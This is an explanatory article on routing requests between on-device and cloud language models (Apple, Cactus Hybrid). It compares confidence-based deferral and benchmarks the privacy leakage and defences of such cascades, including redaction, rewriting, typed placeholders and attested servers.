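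### Apple's device and server models

Apple's 2026 generation has two on-device language models. One has 3 billion parameters. The other has 20 billion, kept in the device's storage, but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple sets that number in advance for each use. Three larger models run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests the device can't handle.

Apple's privacy statement of September 2026 says that a request may go to Private Cloud Compute when it needs a model with more computational power than the device can provide. In the statement's examples, where the processing happens depends on the feature. A model on the device selects priority notifications, while the image generator sends the user's description to a server. In December 2025, Apple also said that a model on the device analysed whether the device could complete each task. The newer statement omits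 this sentence, so it is unclear whether the device still performs this check. Neither version mentions confidence in an answer the device has already produced.

In other companies' apps, the developer chooses whether to use the on-device model or a server model. An Apple employee wrote in a forum thread, *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, that the software for these apps never used Private Cloud Compute. That changed in June 2026, when Apple (2026) opened a server model to apps with fewer than 2 million downloads. Switching to it takes one line of code. The server model needs a connection and has a daily limit per user, but it accepts about 32,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 or 8,000 on the device.

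Apple advises developers to test both the on-device model and the server model on their own feature before choosing. But a choice based on average quality sends every input to the same model. A confidence threshold could keep the easy inputs on the device even if the server model is better on average.

### Cactus Hybrid

Cactus, a start-up whose software runs language models on phones, does use uncertainty to decide when to call a larger model. InfoQ's *Cactus v1* describes an earlier version with an optional cloud fallback for complex or long tasks. The newer Cactus Hybrid adds a probe with about 65,000 parameters to Gemma 4 E2B, which Google also uses as the base for one preview version of Gemini Nano. After the model answers, the probe estimates confidence in the answer, and the app sends the same prompt to a larger model if that confidence is below the developer's threshold.

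Cactus tested the probe on 12 benchmarks that it hadn't used in training. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers:

| Benchmarks | Probe | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Text (5) | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Pictures (3) | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Audio (4) | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| All (12) | 0.814 | 0.549 |

The audio result is the most impressive because Cactus trained the probe only on text and pictures. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found that probes often fail on new kinds of questions. The overall gap exaggerates the benefit for text, because token entropy's average is low mainly due to the speech benchmarks, where it ranked answers the wrong way round. A simple linear probe also reached 0.773, so most of the gain doesn't depend on Cactus's design. Cactus doesn't report results for perplexity, which was among the three best signals in Chuang and colleagues' tests.

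The next table shows the share of questions that had to go to the cloud for the pair to match Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap cloud model:

| Benchmark | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 15–20% | 25–30% | 40–50% |
| LibriSpeech (speech) | 25–30% | 35–40% | 55–65% |
| MMBench (pictures) | 30–35% | 40–45% | 50–55% |
| GigaSpeech (speech) | 30–35% | 40–45% | 50–55% |
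| MMAU (audio questions) | 30–35% | 35–40% | 50–55% |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult text questions) | 45–55% | about 90% | – |

Cactus advertises deferral rates of 15% to 35% on most benchmarks, but these are for the 16-bit model. Phones usually need a compressed version, so the 4-bit figures are more relevant. The 4-bit model did worst on MMLU-Pro, where it got only 28% of questions right. The probe was also least useful there, with its AUROC falling towards 0.5, the level of chance. Cactus gives deferral rates for only six of the 12 benchmarks.

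It is also unclear which model answered the deferred questions. Cactus names the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro in the technical documentation but Flash-Lite on its product page. This affects the cost. If the app defers 30% of questions to Pro, and Pro costs more than 3.3 times as much per question as Flash-Lite, sending every question to Flash-Lite would be cheaper.

### Missing figures from real use

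Cactus's results come from its own benchmark tests of its product, and the documents from Google and Apple contain no deferral or error rates. The rates in real use could be very different because they depend on what people ask. With the 4-bit Cactus model, an app for reading charts might defer a quarter of its questions, while an app for difficult exam questions might defer nearly all of them.

Outsiders can measure only part of this. Apple users can export a list of the requests their device sent to Private Cloud Compute, but without a count of the requests handled on the device, they can't calculate the deferral rate. Android developers can calculate it for their own apps. Neither kind of record shows whether the answers were right. Apple or Gboard may also have unpublished rules that use confidence.

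### Which inputs leave the device

On-device processing protects only the inputs that stay on the device. Hartmann, Tran and colleagues (2024) warned in *Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?* that a cascade can forward sensitive data to the remote model. This can happen even when the deferral rate is low, because the difficult inputs may also be the sensitive ones. Suppose an app receives 1,000 questions, 100 of them about the user's health, and sends 60% of the health questions and 15% of the others to the remote model. That is 195 questions, so the developer could truthfully say that about 80% of questions stay on the phone, although 60 of the 100 health questions were sent away.

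Sending only part of a task to the cloud reduces the exposure of private data but doesn't remove it. *HybridFlow* (2025) splits a question into subtasks and sends only some of them to the cloud, along with any private details they need. Joint decoding can also leak private data. In *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026), only the model on the device received the private background to a question. Working with a cloud model raised accuracy by 16 and 19 percentage points on two benchmarks, compared with the better of the two models alone, but the cloud received the tokens the models had agreed on, which could reveal parts of the background.

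### What the pattern of deferral reveals

The choice of model can reveal something about a request's topic, even to someone who can't see the text. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, tested this on 1.7 million real requests, using routers that choose between a weak and a strong model. When set to send half of ordinary requests to the strong model, RouteLLM sent 19% of medical requests there, compared with 52% of other requests of similar length. Sexual requests went to the strong model 10 percentage points more often than comparable ones. Sensitive requests therefore don't always go to the larger model, and developers have to measure the pattern for their own system.

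A single decision reveals little. An observer can update the odds that a request is medical with Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{decision} \mid \text{medical})}{P(\text{decision} \mid \text{other})}$$

If RouteLLM picks the weak model, the last factor is 0.81/0.48, or about 1.7. If 3% of all requests are medical, that choice raises the probability that a given request is medical to only about 5%.

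Many decisions by the same person reveal more than a single one. Chen could use a user's first 20 decisions to distinguish people who often asked medical questions from people who never did, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.54 from message length alone. The medical results are tentative because a language model labelled the requests, and in a check, only about 70% of those it marked as medical seemed to be medical.

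At least six of the 11 routing services and cloud platforms Chen examined can record which model each caller used, even when they don't store the text. An employer could try to work out from these logs which employees often ask about their health. A cascade that starts on a phone may leave no record of the questions it answers locally, which makes such patterns harder to detect. But timing can still reveal them. In networks that stop early on easy inputs, the server's operator can infer from the delay, with over 99% accuracy, where the network stopped, according to *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026).

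One defence is to send the same share of requests to the strong model for every topic. With accurate topic labels, this removed the gap for medical requests and lowered accuracy on a benchmark by at most 0.2 points. With a lightweight topic classifier, it removed only half of the gap. Even with accurate labels, Chen could still identify users who often asked medical questions with an AUROC of 0.60, down from 0.72.

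Another defence is to make some decisions at random, as *AVEC* (2025) does. In simulations, its high-privacy setting still sent about two thirds of queries to the remote model. To hide the pattern, both defences can make a phone send out questions it could have answered itself, a drawback that Chen's cloud routers don't have.

### Removing personal details

The simplest remedy is a local-only mode, such as Firebase's, but users then lose the larger model's help.

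Another option is to remove personal details before deferring. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) compared simple redaction with having a local model rewrite the request. The local model describes the task without the personal details, the cloud model answers this version, and the local model combines that answer with the original request. For example, a message about a named customer's clothes becomes a request to paraphrase a message about "a customer's attire".

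The test used 237 real requests that contained personal details. Quality is the share of answers that a language model judged at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 answers. The cloud model was GPT-4o mini, and the local models were versions of Llama.

| Setup | Quality | Personal details sent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model, original request | 88.2% | 100% |
| Cloud model, redacted request | 77.2% | 0% |
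| Local 8B model alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| Request rewritten by the 8B model | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Request rewritten by a 3B model | 60.9% | 24.9% |
| Request rewritten by a 1B model | 58.0% | 39.3% |

Redaction gave worse answers than the local 8-billion-parameter model alone, so deferring a redacted request wasn't worthwhile here. Rewriting improved on the local model by 4 points, but that is only about nine requests out of 237 and could be chance. The smaller models gave worse answers and leaked more, which is a problem for phones that can't hold the larger one. Li and colleagues rewrote every request, but if a cascade deferred only 30% of requests and these were typical, rewriting them with the 8-billion-parameter model would send about 2% of all personal details.

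Removing details by type can also remove the wrong ones. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) give the example of a peanut allergy, which is relevant when the cloud model suggests snacks but not when it writes a computer program. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to make this distinction. It received the lowest score if any unnecessary sensitive detail remained in the request. Otherwise, its score rose with the share of necessary details it kept, with a penalty for long requests. They report that answers were up to 10 points better on average than with other on-device methods. Training may therefore make rewriting practical on a phone, but rewriting can't hide a detail that the question is about.

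### Placeholders for agents

Rewriting works much less well for agents, because their software tools need exact values, such as a booking code, and a paraphrase may lose or reveal them. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each private value with a label for its type. For example, to work out how much money Alice has left after rent, the cloud model receives only the labels BALANCE and RENT and plans to subtract RENT from BALANCE. The device then fills in the real numbers and does the calculation.

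The table shows results for 50 airline customer-service tasks. The device model had 4 billion parameters, and the last three rows use the strictest privacy setting.

| Setup | Tasks solved | Private details sent |
|---|---|---|
| Device model only | 49% | None |
| Cloud model, no protection | 89% | All |
| Cloud model, details masked by fixed patterns | 67% | 50% |
| Both models, rewritten requests | 55% | 94% |
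| Both models, typed placeholders | 64% | 16% |

Placeholders leaked far less than masking or rewriting, and solved about as many tasks as masking. All three methods solved at least 22 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected cloud model. Rewriting leaked much more than in Li and colleagues' test, probably because agents need exact values and the local model was smaller. Placeholders also fail when the cloud model needs the actual value, such as the destination of a trip the user wants to plan.

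### Cascades that price privacy

A cascade can also weigh privacy when deciding whether to defer. In *Privacy-preserved LLM Cascade via CoT-enhanced Policy Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a system called P3Defer to keep the local answer, send the request unchanged, or mask private words before sending it. Its training reward is the quality of the answer plus a privacy term with an adjustable weight. This weight works much like the penalty for disclosure in the deferral rule.

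With a 2-billion-parameter local model and a 7-billion-parameter server model, P3Defer sent the server 16% to 24% of the private words in three datasets, compared with 56% to 98% for other cascades. It sent 45% to 70% of requests to the server, so making fewer calls explains only part of the reduction. P3Defer also masks private words, but it relies on a fixed list of them and similar spellings, so it may miss a new name.

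The paper's other privacy measure is less convincing. One method sent every maths question to the server, and only 28% of them contained no private information. Another sent 93% of the questions, and supposedly 84% of those contained none. Leaving out 7% couldn't have made such a large difference.

### Attested servers

Attestation protects a request without changing it. The server's hardware signs a description of the software the server is running, and the device sends the request only if that software is on an approved list. Apple uses this method for Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that it can't access the data, that the servers delete the data after answering, and that independent researchers have verified the design. The server model gets the full request, so missing details don't reduce the quality of its answer.

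Users still have to trust the hardware and the companies that make and run it. For its most capable model, Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple may record the approximate size of a request, the feature that sent it and how long it took. It says it can't link these records to a user's account. If it could, the records would reveal some of the same patterns as the logs Chen studied, even though the text stayed private.
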